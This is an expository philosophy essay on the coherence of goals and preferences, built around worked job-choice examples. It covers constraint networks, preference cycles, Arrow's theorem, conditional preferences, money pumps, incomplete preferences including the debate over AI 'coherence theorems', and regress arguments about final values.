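Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge in a note that their definition does not handle three or more elements that are incompatible only as a group. The woman with ten spare hours has three such goals. No two of them conflict, so she has no reason to put a negative constraint between any pair. If each goal has a priority of 3, accepting all three scores 9 out of 9, so her goals are perfectly coherent under the model.

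She cannot represent the conflict accurately by choosing better weights. In any network of priorities and pairwise constraints, the score for accepting all three goals equals the sum of the scores for accepting each pair, minus the sum of the scores for accepting each goal alone, plus the score for accepting none. If every smaller selection is scored correctly, the full set must score 6 + 6 + 6 − 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 9, so the network cannot add a penalty that applies only when all three are accepted.

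She could get the right decision by adding a negative constraint of 2 between every two goals, as if each pair conflicted. Accepting two goals would then score 10, and accepting all three only 9. But suppose her father no longer needs her care, and the priority of the orchestra has fallen to 1. Accepting both the training and the orchestra would score 4, while accepting the training and rejecting the orchestra would score 5. The highest-scoring choice would be to leave the orchestra, even though she has time for both.

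Pairwise constraints also give strange results when several options exclude one another. Suppose someone has four job offers, can take only one, and puts a negative constraint of weight 1 between every two of them. Accepting one job satisfies three constraints, but accepting two satisfies four. This is because a negative constraint is satisfied only if she accepts one job in the pair and rejects the other, so rejecting both leaves it unsatisfied, even though turning down two jobs is not incoherent.

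A weight can also be too low to exclude an impossible combination. If the constraint between the demanding job and the part-time post had a weight of 1 instead of 4, the woman would score highest, 12 out of 13, by accepting both. If the numbers that Thagard and Millgram gave DECO are used as weights, Howard's best division also accepts both moving and staying. Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest that a theory of truth may need a stricter rule for negative constraints, because two inconsistent propositions can never both be true. Actions that a person cannot perform together need a stricter rule for the same reason.

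Constraints on larger groups solve these problems. For the woman with ten hours, one can add a constraint that she violates only by accepting all three goals. If it has a weight of 10 and each goal has a priority of 3, accepting all three scores 9 out of 19 and accepting any two scores 16. Accepting two goals together carries no penalty. If the orchestra has the lowest priority, the best division leaves it out, and if her father no longer needs her care, she can keep both of the others. For the four job offers, the constraint would be to accept at most one.

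In general, one such constraint for each minimal conflict set is enough. When the woman also wanted to learn Italian, she had four of these sets, so she would need four constraints. It would be simpler to require that the goals she accepts take no more than ten hours in total, which covers all four sets and any goals she adds later.

The disadvantage is that constraints on more than two elements are very difficult to compute with, according to Thagard and Verbeurgt, whose guarantee of 0.878 applies only to pairs. This hardly matters for a few goals, since the woman can check every combination by hand. She should also treat the ten-hour limit as absolute instead of giving it a weight, because no amount of coherence elsewhere in her life would give her fifteen hours.

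## When preferences conflict: is there a consistent ordering?

A network of constraints sorts options into those a person accepts and those she rejects. But if her first choice falls through, she needs a ranking to know which option she prefers next. Suppose a woman has offers from a bank, a school and a museum, and cares about pay, free time and a short commute.

| Job | Salary | Hours a week | Commute each way |
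|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | £50,000 | 50 | 25 minutes |
| School | £40,000 | 35 | 30 minutes |
| Museum | £30,000 | 37 | 20 minutes |

Suppose a woman is choosing between jobs at a bank, a school and a museum. From best to worst, she ranks them bank, school, museum for pay; school, museum, bank for free time; and museum, bank, school for the commute. Her values conflict because whichever job she takes, another would have been better in some respect.

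This does not make her overall preferences inconsistent. Suppose she would give up £800 a year to work one hour less a week, and £100 a year to shorten her commute by a minute each way. We can then work out the salary that would make a job with 35 hours and a 20-minute commute exactly as good as each offer. For the bank, we subtract £12,000 for the 15 extra hours and £500 for the five extra minutes, which leaves £37,500. The school comes to £39,000 and the museum to £28,400. So she prefers the school to the bank and the bank to the museum, even though her values conflict as much as before.

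Her preferences are also *transitive*, which means that if she prefers one option to a second and the second to a third, she prefers the first to the third. Her preferences could easily have run in a circle if she had not weighed pay against time and had simply preferred whichever of two jobs was better in more respects. The bank beats the school on pay and commute, the school beats the museum on pay and free time, and the museum beats the bank on free time and commute. Her ranking of the jobs by each value is transitive, but majority rule among the values produces a cycle. Voting theorists have known since the eighteenth century that majority rule can produce such cycles, and they call this Condorcet's paradox.

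Requiring a bigger majority does not prevent cyclic preferences. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, consider someone who prefers an option if it is better on at least eleven of twelve counts. Suppose there are twelve jobs and twelve values. On the first value, the jobs rank from 1 to 12, with job 1 best. On the second, they rank from 2 to 12, with job 1 last, and so on, each ranking starting one job later. Then each job beats the next on eleven of the twelve values, and job 12 beats job 1 by the same margin.

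### May's students and other cycles

The mathematician Kenneth May tested whether people actually have circular preferences. According to Bar-Hillel and Margalit's account, he asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. Candidate A was very intelligent, plain and well off. B was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. C was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The three candidates have the same pattern of rankings as the three jobs, so majority rule favours A over B, B over C, and C over A. Seventeen students made these three choices, and none made the reverse choice in all three pairs. Of the other 45, whose choices were transitive, 21 ranked the candidates from most to least intelligent.

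Chance alone could explain why 17 students chose in a circle. Three choices between pairs can come out in eight ways, two of which are circles, so if the students had tossed coins, about 15 of them would have chosen in a circle. But those circles would have gone in both directions, and the chance of all 17 going the same way would be 1 in 65,536. May took this as evidence that the 17 students were using majority rule. Another possibility is that students wavered over each pair but leaned towards the candidate who was better on two counts. If each had a 65% chance of choosing that candidate in each pair, we would expect about 17 circles in the direction May found, but also two or three in the other direction, and there were none.

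May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot reflect people's preferences even approximately, because a utility scale requires transitivity. His experiment does not support such a strong claim, since nearly three-quarters of the students had a consistent order and the choices were only hypothetical. Bar-Hillel and Margalit add that people can make trade-offs between dimensions, and are more inclined to do so when they notice that their choices form a cycle. In a later experiment, *Transitive Mate Preferences*, participants chose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners. All four transitive models accounted for the choices better than the four models that allowed cycles.

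People can also form cycles without counting values. Bar-Hillel and Margalit give an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which an employer cares much more about applicants' intelligence than about their experience. Because he knows that IQ tests are imprecise, he treats a difference of less than three points as a tie and chooses the more experienced applicant. Suppose the first applicant has a score of 115 and seven years' experience, the second has 117 and three years, and the third has 119 and none. He prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because each gap is only two points. But he prefers the third to the first, because that gap is four points. Ignoring a small difference is reasonable in each comparison, but two small differences can add up to a large one.

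How someone asks about a preference can have a similar effect. In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Kim discusses a study in which students chose between a job with a salary of $31,500 and 15 days' holiday and one with $36,500 and five days' holiday. Most said they preferred the second. The researchers later asked what salary would make a job with five days' holiday exactly as good as the first job, and most students named a figure above $36,500. A student who chose the second job and then named $40,000 has circular preferences, because she prefers the $36,500 job to the first job, regards the first job as equal to one with $40,000 and five days, and presumably prefers $40,000 to $36,500 when the holidays are the same.

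Kim argues that people often construct their preferences for the decision in front of them, and that rationality requires coherence only within a single decision problem. To be coherent across every possible decision, people would have to consider the world in more detail than anyone can grasp. This is a good objection to requiring complete coherence, but a weaker excuse for the student, because both questions concern the same few facts about the same jobs and she could compare her answers in a minute.

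### Arrow's theorem within one person

Majority rule treats a person's values like voters, and Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other ways of combining voters' rankings have problems too. According to *Pluralism, Intransitivity, Incoherence*, May suggested a version of Arrow's theorem for the values of one person. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of values, each of which ranks them. We want a rule that turns these rankings into one overall ranking, which must be transitive and must compare every two options. No rule can do this and meet all of the following conditions:

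- *Unrestricted rankings.* The rule works whatever order each value puts the options in.
- *Agreement.* If one option is better than another on every value, it is better overall.
- *Independence.* The overall order of two options depends only on how each value orders those two.
- *No dictator.* No single value decides every comparison regardless of the others.

Majority rule meets the last three conditions, but it doesn't produce a transitive ranking of the three jobs. A points system always does, but it violates independence. Suppose the best job on each value gets two points and the second-best gets one. The bank, the school and the museum then have three points each, so the woman is indifferent among them. If the museum raises its salary to £45,000, it overtakes the school on pay. The museum now has four points, the bank three and the school two. She now prefers the bank to the school,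 although nothing about either has changed.

Putting a price on free time and commuting avoids this problem, but it also violates independence as Stegenga (2015) states it in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*. If the bank raised its salary to £52,000, each of her values would still rank the three jobs in the same order. Yet the bank would now be worth £39,500 to her, £500 more than the school, so her overall preference would change. It would be strange to object to this, because the bank would be paying more, and the amount matters to her as well as the order.

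Independence is more plausible for voting, because a ballot that only ranks the candidates doesn't show how strongly anyone feels, and strength of feeling is hard to compare between voters. A single person can often compare the importance of her own values. *Pluralism, Intransitivity, Incoherence* reports that Susan Hurley rejected May's additional assumptions as implausibly strong, although her work did not rule out that a person's values produce intransitive preferences. Philosophers of science have had a similar debate about choosing between theories by criteria such as accuracy and simplicity. Morreau (2015), in a paper also called *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, summarises Samir Okasha's argument that there is no acceptable algorithm for choosing between theories this way unless the criteria are suitably measurable and comparable.

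The condition against dictators also needs a different justification when it applies to values. A dictator wrongs the other voters by ignoring them, but the students who ranked the candidates by intelligence ignored only good looks and wealth, which can't be wronged. The condition matters for values because letting one value decide everything usually misrepresents what a person cares about. If free time decided everything, the woman would give up £10,000 a year to work one minute less a week.

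A person's rule also may not have to cope with every combination of rankings. The facts about the three jobs determine how each value ranks them, so choosing among these jobs involves only one combination. But next year she may have other offers, and she would like to assess them in the same way. A regular connection among her values can help by ruling out some combinations. If jobs with shorter hours always had shorter commutes, free time and commuting would rank all jobs in the same order. Majority rule would then follow that order, and she would never face a cycle.

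Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, says it is commonly supposed that the theory of individual choice is less problematic than the theory of collective choice. People's ability to compare the strength of their own values supports this view, but only as far as that ability extends. The woman may know what an hour is worth to her but have no idea how much pay would make up for seeing less of her father. If she can only rank jobs on each of these values separately, Arrow's theorem applies to her, and she may have to leave some jobs unranked to avoid cycles.

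### Preferences that depend on other choices

A person's preference about one thing often depends on another. For example, she may prefer white wine with fish and red wine with vegetables. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) develops *conditional preference networks* to represent such preferences, mainly for software that helps people choose. For each variable, such as the wine, a person lists the other variables that affect her preference. She then ranks the variable's possible values for each combination of the other variables' values.

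Each of these preferences holds when all else is equal. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Boutilier and colleagues quote, told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He meant that it would be better than a square one of similar height, wood and price, not that any round table would be better than any square one.

In one of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup whatever the wine. He prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. These preferences determine a complete ranking of the four possible dinners. Fish soup with white wine is best, followed by fish soup with red, vegetable soup with red, and vegetable soup with white. The soup takes priority over the wine, since he prefers fish soup with red wine to vegetable soup with red wine, even though red is the wine he likes less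 with fish soup and more with vegetable soup.

When the preferred value of each of two variables depends on the other, the preferences may or may not be consistent. Suppose a man wants his jacket to match his trousers and his trousers to match his jacket, and each can be black or white. Changing either one improves a mismatched outfit, but changing only one makes a matching outfit worse. Each matching outfit is therefore a *local optimum*, meaning that no single change improves it. His preferences are consistent because he can rank both matching outfits above both mismatched ones. But they don't determine which matching outfit is better, and if he only changes one garment at a time, he will stay with whichever match he reaches first.

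Now suppose a woman can live in the city or the country and can work at an office or at home. She has four conditional preferences:

- If she works at the office, she would rather live in the country, where it is quiet in the evenings.
- If she lives in the country, she would rather work at home, because the office is far away.
- If she works at home, she would rather live in the city, where she can see people.
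- If she lives in the city, she would rather work at the office, because it is round the corner.

Each of these preferences is ordinary. But if she lives in the city and works at the office, she can improve her situation by moving to the country, then by working at home, then by moving back to the city, and then by returning to the office, which puts her back where she began. Her preferences about where to work favour pairing the city with the office and the country with home, while her preferences about where to live favour the opposite pairings. No ranking of the four arrangements can satisfy all four preferences, although any three are consistent, so the problem lies in their combination, as it does in a minimal conflict set of goals.

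She can often find out which preference to give up by asking what each one leaves out. When she compares the city and the country as an office worker, she thinks about quiet and forgets the journey. She does consider the journey when she compares the office and home as a country dweller, but she forgets that at home she would be alone all day. Suppose she decides that a balance of company and quiet matters more to her than convenience. Then she prefers living in the country and working at the office to living and working in the country, so her second preference was not her preference all things considered, and neither was her fourth. Her two values still conflict over every arrangement, but she no longer lets a different value decide each comparison.

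Boutilier and colleagues prove that a network is always consistent if the dependence among its variables does not run in a circle. At least one variable must then depend on no other. One can rank every outcome with the best value of that variable above every outcome with the second-best value, and so on. That variable is fixed within each of these groups, so one can repeat the procedure with the remaining variables until none are left. The resulting ranking satisfies every conditional preference. The best outcome is also easy to find, because one chooses the best value of each independent variable first, and then the best value of each dependent variable given the values already chosen.

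The proof assumes that the person is never indifferent between two values of a variable. Suppose the diner didn't care which soup he had, whatever the wine, but still wanted the wine to suit the soup. Then he would prefer fish soup with white wine to fish soup with red, rank fish soup with red equal to vegetable soup with red, and prefer vegetable soup with red to vegetable soup with white. But since he doesn't care about the soup, he would also have to rank vegetable soup with white equal to fish soup with white, which he has just ranked above it. He probably means that the soup and the wine should match, and he can say so by treating them as a single choice among four dinners.

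The woman choosing where to live and work can also rank her four arrangements directly. This is impractical for large problems, because 20 variables with two values each have more than a million combinations. Boutilier and colleagues had difficulty thinking of natural examples of circular dependence in many domains, though they mention web pages, where the best way to present one part may depend on the parts around it and vice versa.

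### The money pump

One argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is that someone could exploit them for profit. Suppose the woman with three job offers prefers the bank to the school, the school to the museum, and the museum to the bank. She has accepted the school. An agent who can rearrange the offers charges her £10 to exchange the school for the bank, another £10 to exchange the bank for the museum, and another £10 to exchange the museum for the school. She now has the job she started with and £30 less. The argument has five premises:

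1. If she prefers one thing to another, she will pay a small amount to exchange the second for the first.
2. Her preferences stay the same throughout.
3. She decides about each exchange without considering the others.
4. It is worse for her to end up where she started with less money.
5. If her preferences lead her to a result that is worse by her own standards than one she could have had, they are irrational.

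The first premise fails in some competitive situations, where an option's worth depends on the option rejected. Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue that the money pump does not apply to these cases. Suppose a player of rock, paper, scissors must choose one of two moves, and her opponent gets the other. She takes paper over rock, scissors over paper, and rock over scissors. Her choices form a cycle, but nobody can exploit this by offering her trades, because paper is worth having only when her opponent has rock. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, also emphasises that choice is essentially comparative, and argues that some intransitive preferences are rational.

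The fourth premise is usually true of jobs but not of everything. Someone who pays to go to the seaside and then pays to come home is poorer and back where she began, but she has had a holiday. The argument works only for people who care solely about what they have at the end.

The third premise seems the weakest, because people can look ahead. If the woman knows about all three exchanges, she can see that giving up the bank for the museum will lead her to give up the museum for the school. She prefers the bank to the school, so she should stop after the first exchange. That costs her £10 but leaves her with a job she prefers to her original one.

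However, a cleverer agent can exploit her foresight. Suppose she starts with the bank, and the agent offers to leave her alone for £10. If she refuses, he will offer her the school in exchange for the bank, and if she refuses that too, he will offer her the museum. She knows that she would take the museum at the last step, since she prefers it to the bank. She would therefore take the school at the second step, because she prefers it to the museum. So her choice at the first step is between the bank with £10 less and the school. She prefers the bank even with £10 less, so she pays, although she could have kept the bank for nothing by refusing all three offers. She can avoid this by resolving to refuse everything, but then she must be ready to turn down the museum at the last step, even though she prefers it to the bank.

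She can still reply that no such agent exists. Bar-Hillel and Margalit accept that the consequences of intransitive choice are a nuisance but deny that they always show irrationality, since removing a cycle can be worse than keeping it. But cyclic preferences also cause trouble without an agent. If the woman has to choose one of the three jobs, she will prefer another to whichever she chooses. She could compare two and then compare the winner with the third, but the result would depend on which two she compared first. If she starts with the bank and the museum, she ends up with the school. If she starts with the bank and the school, she ends up with the museum. Her preferences are therefore little help in choosing, since they can lead her to any of the three jobs.

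### Gaps in a ranking

A person can avoid cycles without ranking every option. Suppose the woman is unsure what an hour of free time is worth to her, but is confident it is between £600 and £800 a year. The school is worth £39,000 at either figure, while the bank is worth £40,500 at £600 and £37,500 at £800. Both are better than the museum at any figure in this range. So she can rank the museum last, but she has no settled preference between the bank and the school.

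She is not indifferent between them, because then a rise of £100 at the bank would lead her to prefer it. The rise makes no difference here, because the school would still be better at £800 and the bank at £600. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) calls this a *preferential gap*. In his example, someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and may still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. Preferences with such gaps are *incomplete*.

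The philosopher Isaac Levi held that a person can choose rationally without resolving a conflict among her values. In his view, she may choose any option that is best under at least one weighting she has not ruled out. The woman may therefore take the bank or the school, but not the museum. Arrow required a society's preferences to rank all the feasible options, with ties allowed. Levi (1982) discusses this requirement and the complaint that it treats society as an agent. If individuals need not have a complete ranking, it is hard to see why a society must have one.

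Someone with incomplete preferences can also lose money to a money pump. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar. She has no preference between these and the album, so she might trade them for the album. She also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so she might then trade the album for the egg, leaving her a dollar poorer. But she can avoid this loss by keeping the album, which doesn't require her to act against a preference, as the woman with cyclic preferences had to.

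Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. If she has given up the egg and the dollar, for example, she must not accept the egg alone. He argues that this policy never requires her to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose the policy made her reject option A in favour of option B, which she liked even less. A must be worse than some option C that she had turned down, or the policy would allow her to choose A. By transitivity, B would also be worse than C. Everything left to her would then be worse than C, and since she could foresee this, she would not have turned C down.

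If she considers only the album and the egg, and has no preference between them, she has no reason to refuse an exchange. But she has already given up a dollar, and remembering this gives her a reason to keep the album. The policy means that two people with the same preferences and the same options may have to choose differently because of what each has turned down. This is a problem if rational choice should depend only on the future, but it isn't unusual, since people who keep to plans also let their past choices guide them.

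The economist Michael Mandler distinguished two meanings of "preference". If a person prefers whatever she would choose, her preferences are complete, because she will choose something if she has to, but there is less reason to expect them to be transitive. The owner of the egg might choose the album over the egg and a dollar, and the egg over the album. Transitivity would then require her to choose the egg over the egg and a dollar, which she would never do. If preferences are instead her judgments about what is better, it is reasonable to expect transitivity but not completeness, because she may have no judgment about the egg and the album. An argument that preferences must be both complete and transitive may rely on the first meaning for completeness and the second for transitivity.

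### Do "coherence theorems" require a single utility function?

Writers on AI have argued about these questions because some of them used money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems would behave. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. These writers claimed that, according to certain "coherence theorems", any agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility is liable to choose a *dominated strategy*, which is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Advanced systems would presumably avoid dominated strategies, so they concluded that such systems would maximise the expectation of a single utility function.

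Thornley replied that none of the theorems people cite establishes this. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over gambles fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, including completeness and transitivity, but their theorem does not concern dominated strategies. The *complete class theorem* does, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start. "Dutch book" arguments, in which a bettor accepts bets that guarantee a loss, restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but he assumes completeness in arguing for the other three. So if an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation by following Thornley's policy, these arguments do not show that it must maximise expected utility.

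One critic answered in the comments with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every exchange between states of the world, and nobody can profit from it through any series of exchanges. If it would pay to go from state A to state B, and from B to C, it must demand payment to go from C back to A. Otherwise someone could take it round the loop and collect money. The critic therefore thought it was wrong to say that coherence theorems don't exist, and unfair to expect a summary in English to list every assumption. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) later offered another theorem, for a simple setting without chance where the agent's values concern only the state of the world at some final time.

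Thornley accepted that the critic's result was a theorem, but pointed out that it only excludes cycles and does not show that the agent's preferences fit a utility function. The critic agreed that setting a price on every exchange already assumes completeness. The critic also agreed that no coherence theorems exist if such a theorem must derive expected utility solely from avoiding dominated strategies. The remaining disagreement was largely about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or had only left out an assumption.

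The assumption matters a good deal to someone with several values. To complete her ranking of the three jobs, the woman who values an hour of free time at between £600 and £800 would have to decide at least whether it is worth more or less than £700. She may have reasons to decide, for instance if she has to explain her choice to her family. But even if she doesn't, she can avoid losing money to the agent as long as she remembers what she has already turned down.

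## The regress argument: must a chain of values end?

If someone asks the woman with three job offers why free time matters to her, she may say she wants it so she can see her father. One can then ask why she wants that. Philosophers have used such questions to argue that people must value some things for their own sake. The strength of the argument depends on what it means to value one thing because of another, and it can mean at least three things.

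She may value something as a *means*, as she values a bus ticket because it gets her to her father's house. One value may also *justify* another by giving her a reason to hold it. For example, she values keeping her promises because she values treating people with respect. Keeping a promise is one way of respecting someone, not a means of bringing respect about. She may also *endorse* a value, that is, want to be someone who has it. She may be glad she is ambitious, for example, because she wants to be a person who uses her talents.

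One value can depend on another in one of these ways without depending on it in the others. A good blood test result is welcome because health is good, but it isn't a means to health, since it doesn't make anyone healthier. A smoker may value cigarettes as a means to staying calm but wish he didn't value them. A football fan may be glad that he cares about his club even though he can't say what justifies caring about it.

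Each kind of dependence leads to its own regress:

- *Means.* If she values everything only as a means to something else, then she values that further thing only as a means as well, and so on.
- *Justification.* If every value needs another value to justify it, then the value that does the justifying needs a justification too.
- *Endorsement.* If a desire is truly hers only when she endorses it, then the desire with which she endorses it seems to need endorsement as well.

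A chain of values can end, run in a circle or go on forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* calls the corresponding positions foundationalism, coherentism and infinitism. It adds that explicit alternatives to foundationalism are hard to find in ethics.

### Aristotle's argument

The classic version of the argument concerns means and ends. Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, observes that people make bridles for the sake of riding, and that riding in war serves the general's strategy. He then argues roughly as follows:

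1. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity.
2. If the process went on to infinity, our desire would be empty and vain.
3. Our desire is not empty and vain.
4. So we do not choose everything for the sake of something else.

Aristotle leaves premise 3 unstated, and a pessimist might deny it. The philosopher Michael Wedin, quoted in *Aristotle on the Best Good* (Vranas 2005), thinks the premise is implausible except perhaps to people already practised in virtue.

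Vranas objects instead that premise 1 overlooks circles. A man might exercise for his health, want to be healthy so that he can work, and work to pay for the gym. He chooses everything for the sake of something else, but he has only three ends. Wedin replies that Aristotle elsewhere counts a process that returns on itself as infinite. Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe reply that someone in a circle could get everything he desires and still gain nothing he really wants, since he wants none of it for its own sake.

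Vranas answers that a circle can include something a person wants both for its own sake and for the sake of something else. If the man also enjoys his work, his desires are not empty, although he still chooses each of his three ends for the sake of another. So even if desire would be empty without something wanted for its own sake, it does not follow that people want anything *only* for its own sake. The weaker conclusion, that people want something for its own sake, is usually enough, because most philosophers who use the regress argument want to show only that some things have final value.

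### One final end or several?

Aristotle's sentence also mentions a single end for the sake of which we desire everything else, and he calls it "the chief good". It is easy to confuse two claims here. One is that every chain of ends stops somewhere, and the other is that there is somewhere that every chain stops. If *E*(*c*, *e*) means that chain *c* stops at end *e*, the claims are

∀*c* ∃*e* *E*(*c*, *e*) and ∃*e* ∀*c* *E*(*c*, *e*)

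where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". Every railway line has a last station, but it doesn't follow that all railway lines have the same last station.

Several philosophers, including Elizabeth Anscombe, Peter Geach and J. L. Ackrill, have accused Aristotle of inferring the stronger claim from the weaker one. Green notes in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift* that Aristotle's critics disagree even about which passage contains the error.

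Vranas defends Aristotle by arguing that he assumes a universal end and uses the regress argument to help show that such an end would be unique and that we would not pursue it for the sake of anything further. Suppose that we pursue everything for the sake of happiness, and that we pursue at least one end for the sake of nothing else. That end must be happiness, because we pursue every other end for the sake of happiness. There also can't be another universal end, since we would then pursue happiness for the sake of that one. This makes "the chief good" a suitable name for a universal end.

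Aristotle has a separate reason for believing in a universal end. He thinks political science directs every other pursuit, so its end includes theirs. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* offers a more cautious reading, in which each branching tree of pursuits has one highest good, but there may be several trees.

On either reading, we cannot infer from the regress argument alone how many final values a person has. The woman with ten spare hours may have three final values, and her goals would still conflict if she valued them all only for the sake of happiness.

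### Can value always be passed on?

An infinite regress is not always a problem. Every natural number has a successor, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and almost nobody finds this troubling. It would be more troubling if every event had an earlier cause, because there is good evidence that the past is finite. The two series have the same structure, but only the series of events conflicts with something we have independent reason to believe.

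Nobody has the time or memory to hold infinitely many values, so any chain of values that a person actually holds must either stop or return to an earlier member. But Peter Klein, who defends infinite chains of reasons for beliefs, requires only that the further reasons be available to the believer. Similarly, someone might always have a further answer to "why do you want that?", even if she had never thought about most of the answers. This would not settle whether such a chain could make anything worth wanting.

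The encyclopedia compares such chains to borrowing. Anne needs a bag of sugar and borrows one from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the chain ends, the last lender is a bag short, and we know where Anne's sugar came from. If it never ends, Anne has a bag but nobody is a bag short, so the sugar seems to have come from nowhere. Value that always came from something further along the chain would seem to come from nowhere too.

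Ricki Bliss, who writes about things that depend on other things for their existence, thinks this worry confuses the question of why a particular member of a chain has some property with the question of why any member has it at all. In an endless chain, we can explain why any particular member has the property by pointing to the next one. We can't explain why any of them has it at all, but perhaps we shouldn't expect the chain to explain that. Applied to value, her point is that something whose value depends on a condition really does have that value if the condition is met.

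This is a good reply to the claim that value could never be present in an endless chain, but it gives us no reason to think that value is present. Graham Priest imagines an endless line of objects, each of which is active if the one before it is active and passive if the one before it is passive. They could all be active or all be passive. Likewise, if each thing in an endless chain is valuable if and only if the next one is, they could all be valuable or all be worthless. If such a chain were all someone could cite in favor of buying a bus ticket, they would have no reason to think it worth the fare.

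An infinitist might answer that one thing can explain why another has a property without passing that property on. A woman may be tall because her mother fed her well, and even if the mother is also tall, her height did not make her daughter tall. Bob Hale calls an explanation *transmissive* when it depends on the earlier item having the same property. Klein argues that reasons for beliefs are not transmissive, because one belief can be a reason for another by making it likely to be true, and this does not depend on anything that justifies the first belief. If he is right, the regress of reasons for beliefs may be harmless.

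It is hard to say the same about values. If visiting her father were pointless, a ticket that was good only for visiting him would be pointless too. Justification seems to work the same way. Suppose a man refuses to speak to his divorced sister because he values his family's honour. The refusal may well uphold honour as he understands it, but this justifies the refusal only if that sort of honour is worth upholding.

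Paul Taylor nevertheless held that there could be a world in which everything good was good only as a means to or a part of something else. Its inhabitants would be practical people who knew how to get things done but "had no reason for getting one thing done rather than another". Conee (1980), in *Pleasure and intrinsic goodness*, objects that Taylor describes a world where people *judge* things to be good as means, but gives no reason to think their judgments are true. Taylor's description supports the objection, since people with no reason to prefer one result to another seem to have no reason to prefer its means either.

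### Stopping at final values

The alternative is that chains of value end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if one thing derives its goodness from another, which derives its goodness from a third, we must eventually reach something whose goodness is the source of the rest. Tucker, in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, calls value *derivative* if a thing has it because something else has value, and *ultimate* if it is not derivative. He distinguishes ultimate value from value that is merely non-instrumental. The value of the blood test result, for example, is not instrumental, but it derives from the value of health, so a chain of means can end at something that still needs another value to justify it.

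A value can be ultimate and still have an explanation, so stopping at one need not be arbitrary. Many philosophers think that pleasure is good because of how it feels, which is a fact about pleasure and not a further value. If the woman is asked why her father's pleasure in her visits is good, she can therefore describe what his afternoon is like. Saying that it "just is" good would seem like refusing to answer. The regress returns only if someone insists that every such description needs another value to back it up.

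Monroe Beardsley doubted that we can infer from instrumental value that anything has intrinsic value, meaning value for its own sake. The inference is trivial if we define an instrumentally valuable thing as one that leads to something intrinsically valuable. Beardsley preferred to define it as one that leads to something *valuable*, even if that thing's value is also instrumental. On his definition, we can say without contradiction that some things have instrumental value and nothing has intrinsic value.

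Conee replies that a claim such as "red is a colour" can be obviously true without following from a definition. So Beardsley has shown that the inference needs an argument, but not that it fails.

Beardsley also argued that we can know something is instrumentally valuable without knowing of anything intrinsically valuable. We can see that good health helps people with their pursuits, and that illness causes problems and makes them harder to solve. Conee answers that this shows only that health is useful for getting what people seek, as a steady hand is useful to both a surgeon and a forger. To know that health leads to something good, we would also have to know that some of the pursuits it helps with are worthwhile.

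Beardsley went further, claiming that the concept of intrinsic value has no application because even if something had such value, we could not know it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, things might have intrinsic value even if nobody could know it.

Gilbert Harman, who also saw no inconsistency in an endless series of things each desirable only because of the next, reconstructed the argument for stopping with some simple mathematics. Suppose that every possible state of affairs *y* has a *basic* intrinsic value *b*(*y*), and that the total value of anything *x* is

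*V*(*x*) = Σ *b*(*y*) × p(*y* | *x*)

Here Σ means we add up the results for every *y*, and p(*y* | *x*) is the probability of *y* given *x*. If a medicine gives a patient an 80% chance of a recovery with a basic value of 10, and affects nothing else of value, its total value is 8. A term in the sum can be positive only if some state of affairs has positive basic value, so nothing can have positive total value unless something has positive basic value.

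Harman doubted whether any such function *b* exists. His doubt is fair, since someone can prefer one life to another even if the lives have no separate parts whose values add up to the difference. Rejecting the function removes this proof that chains stop, but it does not show that they can go on for ever.

The medicine also raises the question of whether the argument could prove that anything intrinsically good exists. In Harman's formula, the medicine has a value of 8 even if the patient dies and the recovery never happens. Conee rejects this way of valuing means because he thinks that instrumental value depends on what would actually result, not on what is likely. But he reaches a similar conclusion, that something can have instrumental value even if nothing intrinsically good exists. The boy in the story who plugs a leak in a Dutch dike does something valuable because he prevents a catastrophe,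 even if nothing intrinsically good ever comes of it.

That example gives little support to the view that chains never stop. Plugging the leak is valuable because drowning and losing one's home would be bad. Some of that badness presumably doesn't derive from anything else, so the chain still stops, though at something bad rather than something good.

Conee thinks that a version of the argument succeeds once we set prevention aside. Suppose a ticket makes a trip possible, and the trip leads to a visit worth 10 for its own sake. We could say that the ticket and the trip are each worth 10 as means, but the three together are worth 10, not 30, because the value of the ticket and the trip is just the value of the visit. Now consider all the worthwhile effects in a world as a single whole. Nothing in that world can have more instrumental value than the whole provides. To find the value of the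 whole without counting anything twice, we ignore the value each part has as a cause, since it already appears in the part's effects, and count only the value the parts have for their own sake. If they have none, the whole is worth nothing, and so nothing has instrumental value.

This way of counting is clearly right when a chain stops. In an endless chain, though, it leaves out the value of every member because that value is to be counted further along, and it is never counted. An infinitist could say that Conee has assumed what he needed to prove. She would still have to say how much value an endless chain of means contains, and nothing in the chain seems to settle this.

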